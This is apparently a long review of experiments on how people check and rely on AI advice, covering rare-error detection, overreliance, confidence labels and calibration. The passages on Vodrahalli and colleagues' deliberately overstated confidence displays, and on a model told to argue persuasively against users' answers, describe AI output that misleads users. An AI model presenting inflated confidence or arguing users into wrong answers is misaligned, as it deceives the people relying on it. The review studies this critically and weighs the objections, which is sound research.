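Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital practice. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic,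 and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated with real patients, which would tend to reduce the effect they found. But a needless recall does no harm in a laboratory, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report a cancer there.

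A simple model helps to explain why people miss more when targets are rare. Suppose each output looks more or less suspicious to the person checking it. Suspicion follows a bell curve for right outputs and another for wrong ones, with the averages d standard deviations apart. The person objects when suspicion passes a threshold. If q is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

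threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − q)/q)/d

measured in standard deviations above the average for right outputs. With d = 2.5 and half the outputs wrong, the threshold is 1.25. The person catches 89% of errors and objects to 11% of right outputs. If only 5% are wrong, the best threshold rises to 2.43. The person then catches 53% of errors and objects to just 0.8% of right outputs, although their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

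Missing nearly half the errors is the best policy here only if a missed error does as much harm as a needless objection. If it does r times as much harm, the term (1 − q)/q becomes (1 − q)/(rq). At an error rate of 5% and r = 19, the threshold is 1.25 again, and the person should catch 89% of errors. A low catch rate can therefore be sensible or a serious failure, depending on how much harm the errors do.

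The evidence supports a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

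### How far the prevalence effect applies to AI errors

An AI that is 95% accurate errs about as often as targets appeared in many of these studies, most of which used a prevalence of 2% to 5%. But people who use AI seldom get immediate feedback on each answer, so the effect may be weaker for them. They also see a proposed answer, which may discourage them from looking for another.

AI users may also miss errors through complacency, and response times in Matzen and colleagues' follow-up help separate this from the prevalence effect. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who caught it, and the gap widened as the AI became more accurate. Those who accepted it probably hadn't looked closely at the letter in the box. People who overlooked an unmarked T spent about as long on the image as those who found it, so they had probably searched and failed. Complacency therefore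 better explains why people accepted false alarms, and the prevalence effect may account for some of the misses.

Adding reviewers does not always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous but got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, each student missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting makes things worse when most voters are wrong. Requiring only one objection would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

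Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. The platform mixed in test images with known answers and gave feedback on those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when 50% of the test images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. They also missed fewer when they could give a probability instead of a yes or no. An employer could similarly plant known errors in AI output. Reviewers would then expect more errors, though they would probably also reject more correct output.

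### Experiments with language models

Most of these tasks involve images, but recent experiments have tested language models in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied a model's accuracy. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's first answer, whether or not that answer was right.

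When the model had been right in every earlier conversation, 23 of the 24 students who heard a false argument in the last conversation accepted it. When it had been right half the time, 15 of 21 did. Even after four wrong answers in a row, the model persuaded 61% of students in the last conversation, counting both true and false arguments.

These conditions are extreme because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and students had been very unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21%. A student who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who has just been right four times in a row. The student then accepts a wrong answer even though their trust fits all the available evidence.

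Jones and colleagues report that people learned to trust the better model more only when they received feedback. With feedback, helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. A typical chatbot user rarely finds out whether an answer was right, so accuracy may affect their reliance less than the first experiment suggests.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) also tested how people respond when a helpful AI begins to fail. Participants answered questions about videos with an AI's help, and in the last of three rounds the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. When participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to about 20%. They gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones without watching that part.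 The experiment had no group whose AI was less accurate from the start, so it doesn't show that the AI's earlier good record caused the overreliance.

People can also follow an AI that is usually wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations. The analysis covered 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, and its main answer was right on only 46 of them. Participants adopted its suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

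The 61% overstates how much harm the AI did. People who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong were still right 22% of the time, presumably because its second answer was sometimes correct. On the questions the model got wrong, people with AI help were right 25% of the time, compared with 19% for people without it. The suggestions therefore did not lower accuracy on average, and mainly failed to help people who would have been wrong anyway.

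### How errors affect later use

Other experiments measure whether people keep using an AI after seeing it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI drawing ten diagrams and making one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The middle column shows the average reward if the AI's success rate stays the same.

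| Errors in ten diagrams | Average reward per attempt | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the average reward fell by 20 cents. They bid furthest below the average reward when the AI was most accurate, the opposite of overtrust. They may have disliked the risk of losing money, or doubted that they could write a good prompt, which success also depended on.

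Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents for easy diagrams and 25 cents for hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which failures on easy tasks damaged trust more, so the effect may depend on the task. Neither result shows whether people would notice such errors in their own work, because participants in the experiment were told about every failure.

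### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the AI lead to better decisions? | Accuracy of final decisions with and without it |
| Will a person stop an error when one occurs? | Share of AI errors caught |
| How much harm gets through? | Number of escaped errors, weighted by harm |
| Does wrong advice replace right answers? | Share of right first answers that people keep |
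| Will people go on using the AI? | Bids or choices after they have seen errors |

These measures can lead to different conclusions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with a language model. But when they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time, so a hospital could not count on them to catch the model's errors.

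*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people review court papers in cases where the defendant has not responded. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from following its correct advice outweighed the losses from overreliance.

Across these experiments, a more accurate AI usually led to better decisions. The catch rate often fell, but less consistently, and much of the evidence comes from a single research group. Even when the catch rate falls, fewer errors can get through, because the AI makes fewer of them. If an AI makes half as many errors, more get through only if the share that people miss more than doubles. That can't happen if people already miss at least half, so an increase is most likely for errors that people used to catch easily.

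Matzen and colleagues' first experiment contains one possible case of more errors getting through as the AI became more accurate. When AI accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, the AI made half as many false alarms, but the share that people failed to catch rose from 3% to 11%, so the average number that got through rose from 0.24 to 0.44 per person. These numbers are small enough that the increase could be due to chance. In every condition with reported catch rates, fewer false alarms and fewer misses got through at 90% accuracy than at 70%. This is better than the checking model predicts for a user who checks optimally, because in that model the escape rate stays constant until the user stops checking.

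### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Very accurate systems are hard to study because they make so few errors. Measuring the share of errors people catch to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 errors. To see that many, people would have to check about 7,700 outputs at 95% accuracy and about 385,000 at 99.9%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about systems that fail once in a thousand times. They are also short. Bailey found that monitoring of reliable systems kept getting worse with experience, so a single session may underestimate complacency in people who have used a system for months.

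Other features of the experiment could exaggerate overreliance. Matzen and colleagues paid participants $2, and missing a T had no consequences, whereas a tax adviser can lose a client over a mistake. Participants also couldn't learn which kinds of image the AI handled badly, as people at work can with their tasks, because the researchers had made the AI's errors unrelated to how hard an image was.

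The rules for excluding participants can also distort the results. Zhang and colleagues dropped four of their 36 participants because they were right less than half the time on difficult items when the more reliable aid was wrong. They took this as a sign of inattention, but people who rely too much on a reliable aid would produce the same scores. Matzen and colleagues dropped anyone who scored below 60% overall. That removed people who clicked at random without AI, but someone who accepted every output of a 90% accurate AI would have passed.

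## Experiments that show users a confidence score

Most of the experiments described so far did not show people which of the AI's outputs were doubtful. A confidence display can do this, but it helps only if it marks the outputs that are actually doubtful and people respond to it sensibly.

### Labels that fit the advice and labels that don't

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), but people in a pilot study had solved only 26% without help.

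On 8 puzzles the confidence label matched the advice, with high confidence when the AI was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On 7 puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other 5 the label was medium. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers, not of one. They varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. The 8 puzzles alone have an AUROC of 1, and the 7 puzzles alone have an AUROC of 0. Real displays lie between these extremes. Temperature scaling can repair a model's calibration, but it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a developer who uses it shouldn't expect a gain close to 18 points.

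The experiment also measured two kinds of mistake. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they accepted the advice. A score above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
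|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting labels | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Reversed labels | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Reversed labels and high confidence have the same automation bias because both rows describe the same cases, in which wrong advice had a high confidence label. People accepted advice more readily when its label was high, whether or not the advice was right, which supports the claim that users follow confidence signals even when the signals are wrong. But even when wrong advice had a high label, people who had started with the right answer kept it more often than not. Participants also found highly confident advice clearly more useful than unconfident advice, but hardly noticed whether the labels matched the accuracy of the advice.

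Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the gap between 20 points and 2 may partly reflect which puzzles were in each group. Participants showed less automation bias on puzzles labeled medium than on those labeled low, which the labels themselves can't easily explain.

### A display ten points too high or too low

A cleaner test keeps the AI's accuracy the same and changes only the confidence it displays. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third. Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 more tasks.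 They never learned whether an answer was right.

In the overconfident group, 11 of the 42 participants noticed the overconfidence, fewer than the 14 expected if they had all chosen at random among the three possible replies (too low, about right, too high). But participants had very little evidence to judge from, because they had seen only ten answers and received no feedback on them. Even with feedback, it takes more than 100 answers to reliably tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

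In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback during the practice tasks.

| | 60% shown | 70% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told** | | | |
| Noticed the wrong confidence | 29% | – | 26% |
| Advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Misuse | 30% | 28% | 41% |
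| Disuse | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| **Told** | | | |
| Noticed the wrong confidence | 76% | – | 74% |
| Advice adopted | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Misuse | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Misuse means adopting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting right advice. The misuse rate seems to be the share of adopted advice that was wrong, and the disuse rate the share of rejected advice that was right. They can't be shares of all wrong and all right advice, respectively, because the 70% group would then have adopted only about 28% of the advice, not 57%.

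Ten points of overconfidence raised misuse from 28% to 41% and removed more than a third of the benefit people got from having the AI. Ten points of underconfidence removed slightly more of the benefit. In the groups that weren't told, people trusted all three AIs about equally, even though the displayed confidence changed what they did.

When participants were told that the AI was overconfident, most of them recognised it and misuse fell. But they also came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as good as in the other groups. They adopted only 46% of the advice, whereas someone who simply took ten points off each score would have behaved like the 70% group and adopted about 59%. Their gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than before. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, because their example of overconfidence was an AI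 that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

### Trust after confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) designed a betting game to test whether people treat an AI's later answers differently after finding out that a confident answer was wrong. In each of 60 rounds, the player saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

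The AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed confidence of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, but every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The expected calibration error works out at about 0.27, which is poor, and the AUROC at 0.96, which is better than almost any real model achieves. A player who bet that every answer above 45% was right and the rest were wrong would have won 91% of the time.

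Players who saw only such answers bet 7 cents on average and were right 89% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence in rounds 11 to 15, then returned to normal. This group bet 5 cents on average and was right 78% of the time. Five right answers with low confidence had a smaller effect. After the unusual rounds, players earned 4.0 cents per round if the AI had been confident but wrong, 4.2 cents if it had been right but unconfident, and 5.2 cents if it had behaved normally throughout.

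Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. Earnings in this table are from round 19 onwards.

| Confident errors | Earnings | Average bet after round 40 | Correct bets after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
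| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

One confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five confident errors, players became almost as good as the control group at judging which answers were right, but they still bet less, so the lasting damage was mostly undertrust. This undertrust was reasonable at first, because a player who has just lost five bets in a row can't know that the AI is back to normal, but it was harder to justify after 25 good rounds.

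The distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In another version, the AI answered trivia and maths questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other.

Unlike these players, chatbot users seldom learn the truth within seconds, so they can keep following a misleading score, as Li and colleagues' participants did.

### How a label can change decisions but not accuracy

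Fregosi and colleagues had no group that received the advice without labels, so their result shows that fitting labels are better than reversed ones, but not how much labels help compared with having none.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) compared decisions made with and without a displayed confidence level. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were perfectly calibrated and moderately good at separating right advice from wrong advice (AUROC 0.70). All students got feedback after every mission.

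The students used the labels. They accepted 91% of right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident (the hit rate), and they rejected 64% and 74% of wrong advice, respectively (the correct rejection rate). Yet overall they did no better than students without labels. Multiplying these rates by the number of missions of each kind shows why.

| In every 100 missions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
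|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 41.0 of 45 | 3.2 of 5 | 44.2 of 50 |
| Somewhat confident | 26.1 of 30 | 14.8 of 20 | 40.9 of 50 |
| All missions with labels | 67.1 of 75 | 18.0 of 25 | 85.1 of 100 |
| All missions without labels | 66.0 of 75 | 18.3 of 25 | 84.3 of 100 |

A high confidence label made the students accept more advice, both right and wrong, and a low label made them reject more of both. In each case the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. The labels changed how readily the students objected but did not improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

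Shifting the threshold is still the correct response to a good label, but in the threshold model from the discussion of the prevalence effect, it could have raised the students' share of right decisions by at most 1.5 percentage points. The students' sensitivity, d, was about 2. With that sensitivity and no labels, the best threshold gives 87.3% right decisions. With labels, the best policy is to use a higher threshold for highly confident advice and a lower one for the rest, which gives 88.8%.

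The gain is small because the students were already good at the task. In practice missions without the aid, they had been right 82–84% of the time, more often than the aid was. They also had up to 25 seconds to examine each mission. By contrast, Fregosi and colleagues' participants could seldom solve the puzzles, so they had little besides the label to help them judge the advice.

A label also helps more if low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots made decisions about ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which is a good rule when that advice is right 25% of the time but would be a bad one if it were right 60% of the time. With confidence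 information, the pilots followed wrong advice less often.

In two earlier experiments, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Graded confidence did not help in any of the several formats they tested. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms have helped when people had a second task to do at the same time. This fits the checking model, in which a display is useful mainly because it saves checking time. The students they tested spent 12.0 seconds on somewhat confident advice and 10.3 seconds on highly confident advice, but their average time was about the same as that of students who saw no labels.

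The same experiment tested an alternative to a confidence label, a panel showing how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores. The panel did improve sensitivity, from 1.8 to 2.2. It helped people accept correct advice, but the share of wrong advice they rejected hardly changed.

### Which AIs and which users benefit

Showing confidence can make results worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort distorted photos into 16 categories with help from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was worse than people working alone, one was about as good and one was better. Half of the participants saw only the classifier's top choice, and the others saw its confidence in every category as a shade of green.

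Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. If people are right 80% of the time without the display, their accuracy would rise by about 2 percentage points with the best classifier and fall by about 4.5 with the worst. Surprisingly, the display made people less likely to switch to the best classifier's answer and more likely to switch to the worst one's.

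Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people used the best classifier's low scores as a reason to keep their own answers, while the worst classifier's scores misled them. The worst classifier had the largest calibration error, so the experiment can't separate the effects of low accuracy and bad calibration. The green shades also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have helped or distracted people regardless of the confidence scores.

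How much a person gains from working with AI also depends on how well they know their own ability. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photos of faces and asked how likely the person in each photo was to be over 21. Two-thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photos. They knew the estimate was calibrated and that the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

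People were right about 65.5% of the time without the AI and gained 6.9 points on average with it. Even so, 68% of them did worse than they would have by copying the AI's answer every time. One likely reason is that they were overconfident in themselves. Without the AI, the average participant's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points.

Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own performance more accurately gained more. A one standard deviation difference in that accuracy corresponded to 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. More confident people lost more by overriding the AI when it was right, and less confident people lost more by following it when it was wrong.

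Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone judged their own ability perfectly, AI help would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by 61%, compared with 34% in the experiment. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumes people trained to judge themselves accurately would behave like those who already do. It still suggests a limit of any confidence display, because users deciding whether to accept an answer marked 75% must also know how likely they are to be right themselves. Most of these participants overestimated that likelihood.

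One experiment appears to contradict the claim that people follow an AI's confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true, with the help of a fictitious AI lie detector. Its accuracy was 54% for some participants and 89% for others. The AI and the participants both rated each statement on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The more confident the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further people's judgments were from its own.

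This is partly arithmetic, because a person who ignores the AI and always places the slider near the middle will also be further from its extreme judgments than from its moderate ones. But arithmetic doesn't explain why the gap grew with confidence only when the AI judged a statement to be a lie. A high confidence score evidently has less influence when acting on it means accusing somebody. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar because of the social consequences. Because of this reluctance, people using the accurate AI had an AUROC of only 0.76 in telling lies from truths, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone.

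### The case for overstating confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue that the purpose of a confidence display is to improve the final decision, so developers should fit it to how people respond and not only to how often the AI is right. People who underuse good advice, for example, might do better if the display exaggerated the AI's confidence.

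In one of their theoretical examples, overstating the AI's confidence makes a person more accurate. The person's chance of being right is the square of the confidence they feel, and they follow the AI only if its displayed confidence is at least ten percentage points higher than their own. Someone who feels 80% sure is therefore right 64% of the time but won't follow an AI that displays less than 90%. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right and displays 75%, the person keeps their own answer and is right 64% of the time. If it displays 91%, they switch and are right 75% of the time.

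To fit a display to real people, Vodrahalli and colleagues first recorded how participants revised their answers after seeing advice. They did so only about half the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict these revisions and used it to choose a new display. If A is the logarithm of the odds that the AI's answer is right, the new display shows

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × A + β)))

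With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the display shows 73% instead of 50% and 86% instead of 70%. The AI's answers and the order of the scores stay the same, so only calibration gets worse.

Researchers tested the new display on 50 people for each of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right 78–90% of the time. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that final accuracy improved by about 2 to 6 points. Another test, with British participants, found gains of 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

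This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that ten points of overconfidence reduced the benefit of AI. Both studies used photos of cities, but Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice on cities was right 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people alone, while Li and colleagues' AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 65%. Almost anything that makes users follow the AI more will raise accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, but if it is only slightly better, the extra wrong advice they accept can outweigh the extra right advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, with a predicted gain of 3.1 points at 85% accuracy and only 0.7 points at 75%.

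### Objections to overstated confidence

The most obvious objection to displaying an exaggerated confidence score is that it is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say their method is not suitable for practical use. In the Stanford HAI article, Zou replies that mistakes are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that an honest score doesn't prevent harm either if people ignore it. This is a fair point about average accuracy, but people may also use the score to decide how long to check, not only to choose between their own answer and the AI's. If the true chance of an error is 25% and the display implies 9%, a user in Lijo's example who believes it will check for about five minutes less than they should. Li and colleagues add that a company with an interest in the decision could exaggerate the score for its own benefit. Users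 would have no easy way to tell this from a helpful exaggeration, since few of them notice either.

Another objection to exaggerating confidence is that users learn from the AI's errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's responses stay the same over time. An exaggerated display produces more confident errors, and the betting game suggests that a handful of these can reduce trust for a long time if users find out about them. Dhuliawala and colleagues don't see the two results as contradictory, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't examine changes over time. Nobody has tested a deliberately exaggerated display on people who use it for months and learn the results. When Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, they followed it less than they followed a calibrated one, so a developer who admits to exaggerating may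 also lose the benefit.

Rare but very harmful errors are a more serious problem, which grows as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With an honest display, users reject 150 of the right answers and accept 50 of the wrong ones. With an exaggerated display, they reject only 100 right answers but accept 60 wrong ones. If every rejected right answer leads to a wrong decision, the exaggerated display results in 40 fewer wrong decisions. But if accepting a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, users are worse off. As AI becomes more accurate, exaggeration looks better on average because there is more right advice to accept, but users also become less likely to reject the remaining wrong answers.

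Vodrahalli and colleagues' method can take this into account. A developer could choose the display that minimises expected harm rather than the one that gives the best predictions, and for dangerous tasks that might mean understating the AI's confidence. The developer would need to know how much harm each kind of error does and how people respond to the display. The experiment didn't include experts, so their responses are hard to know.

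### Matching the AI's confidence to the user's own

Designers can also fit a display to its users without making it false. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) start from the fact that a user combines the AI's confidence level with their own. They assume that a rational user is consistent, so a doctor who would treat a patient at given levels of confidence would also treat if either level were higher.

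They prove that such a user may be unable to make the best decisions even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. In this invented example, a doctor and an AI judge whether 500 patients would benefit from a treatment. Each cell shows how many patients would actually benefit.

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 50 of 200 (25%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Doctor confident | 70 of 100 (70%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
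| All patients | 120 of 300 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, as the bottom row shows. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 57.5% of the patients they feel confident about would benefit, compared with 41.7% of the others. But when the doctor is confident, the treatment is more likely to work if the AI shows 40% than if it shows 60%. The best policy is therefore to treat confident cases when the AI shows 40% but not when it shows 60%, which gives 350 right decisions. A sensible doctor would not choose this policy without having seen the table. The best consistent policy, which is to treat everyone except the doubtful cases where the AI shows 40%, gives 340.

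This can happen because the AI is calibrated only on average over cases where the doctor feels doubtful and cases where they feel confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence "human-aligned" if the true probability never falls when the AI's confidence, the user's confidence or both rise. With perfect alignment, some consistent policy is always best. With imperfect alignment, the loss is at most proportional to the worst violation.

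One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show a doubtful doctor 25% or 75% and a confident doctor 70% or 45%. These numbers are both aligned and true, so the method avoids the main ethical objection to exaggeration. However, the system has to ask for the user's confidence before it shows a score, and two doctors may see different scores for the same patient.

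Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. In each round, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence. The AI then showed its own confidence that the card was red, and the player could revise the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' by changing which cards they saw. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards tended to hide the difference between the true share of red cards and the AI's estimate.

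When players' first guesses were poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to change to the best guess. This supports the theory that calibration alone is not enough, because the AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups. But the groups also saw different cards, so players' own information was more misleading in some groups than in others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by comparing only players whose first guesses were equally good or bad.

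In a fairer test, a fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence of a benefit was strong when their first guess had been right, but only weak when it had been wrong. Finer adjustment might produce a larger benefit.

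Alignment may also make a display easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment makes it possible to find the best decision policy more efficiently. The card game lasted only 24 rounds, too few to show whether people learn faster from an aligned AI.

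## Experiments on wording, tone and marked passages

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score or label. Users have to guess how sure the AI is from cues such as the answer's wording, its length and how quickly it appeared, and from what they already believe about AI.

### Confidence that people read into an unmarked answer

People tend to credit an AI with more confidence than a person who behaves in the same way. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, 113 people practised spotting a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. They then watched 88 such choices attributed to another person and 88 attributed to a robot, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each choice seemed. A computer had generated both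 sets of choices from the accuracy and response times of the same earlier participant.

The robot's perceived confidence averaged 54 and the person's 46. Right choices averaged 55 and wrong ones 45, so being a robot raised perceived confidence nearly as much (8.5 points) as being right (10.7). Faster choices also seemed more confident. The gap between AI and person appeared again when the AI was described as a "computer algorithm" and when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. It was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants were more willing to change their own choice on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

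The last experiment is the most relevant to what happens when AI improves. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants no longer received feedback. They still thought the one with the better record was more confident. An algorithm's good reputation can therefore work like a confidence display, even when it no longer matches its accuracy.

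These results don't show that people overestimate an AI's accuracy. A rating of 54 on a scale from "not confident at all" to "very confident" is not a probability, so it can't be compared with the share of correct choices. The agents also made only simple choices and wrote no text.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which users systematically overestimated the accuracy of language models' written answers. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, users estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

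Users also look for warning signs in the text itself. In *U-Lens*, before they built a tool for checking long answers, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in biographies and explanations written by a small language model. Participants distrusted very specific details, but also vague statements, densely packed facts and contradictions. When they knew little about the topic, they often felt unsure about a whole passage but couldn't point to anything in particular.

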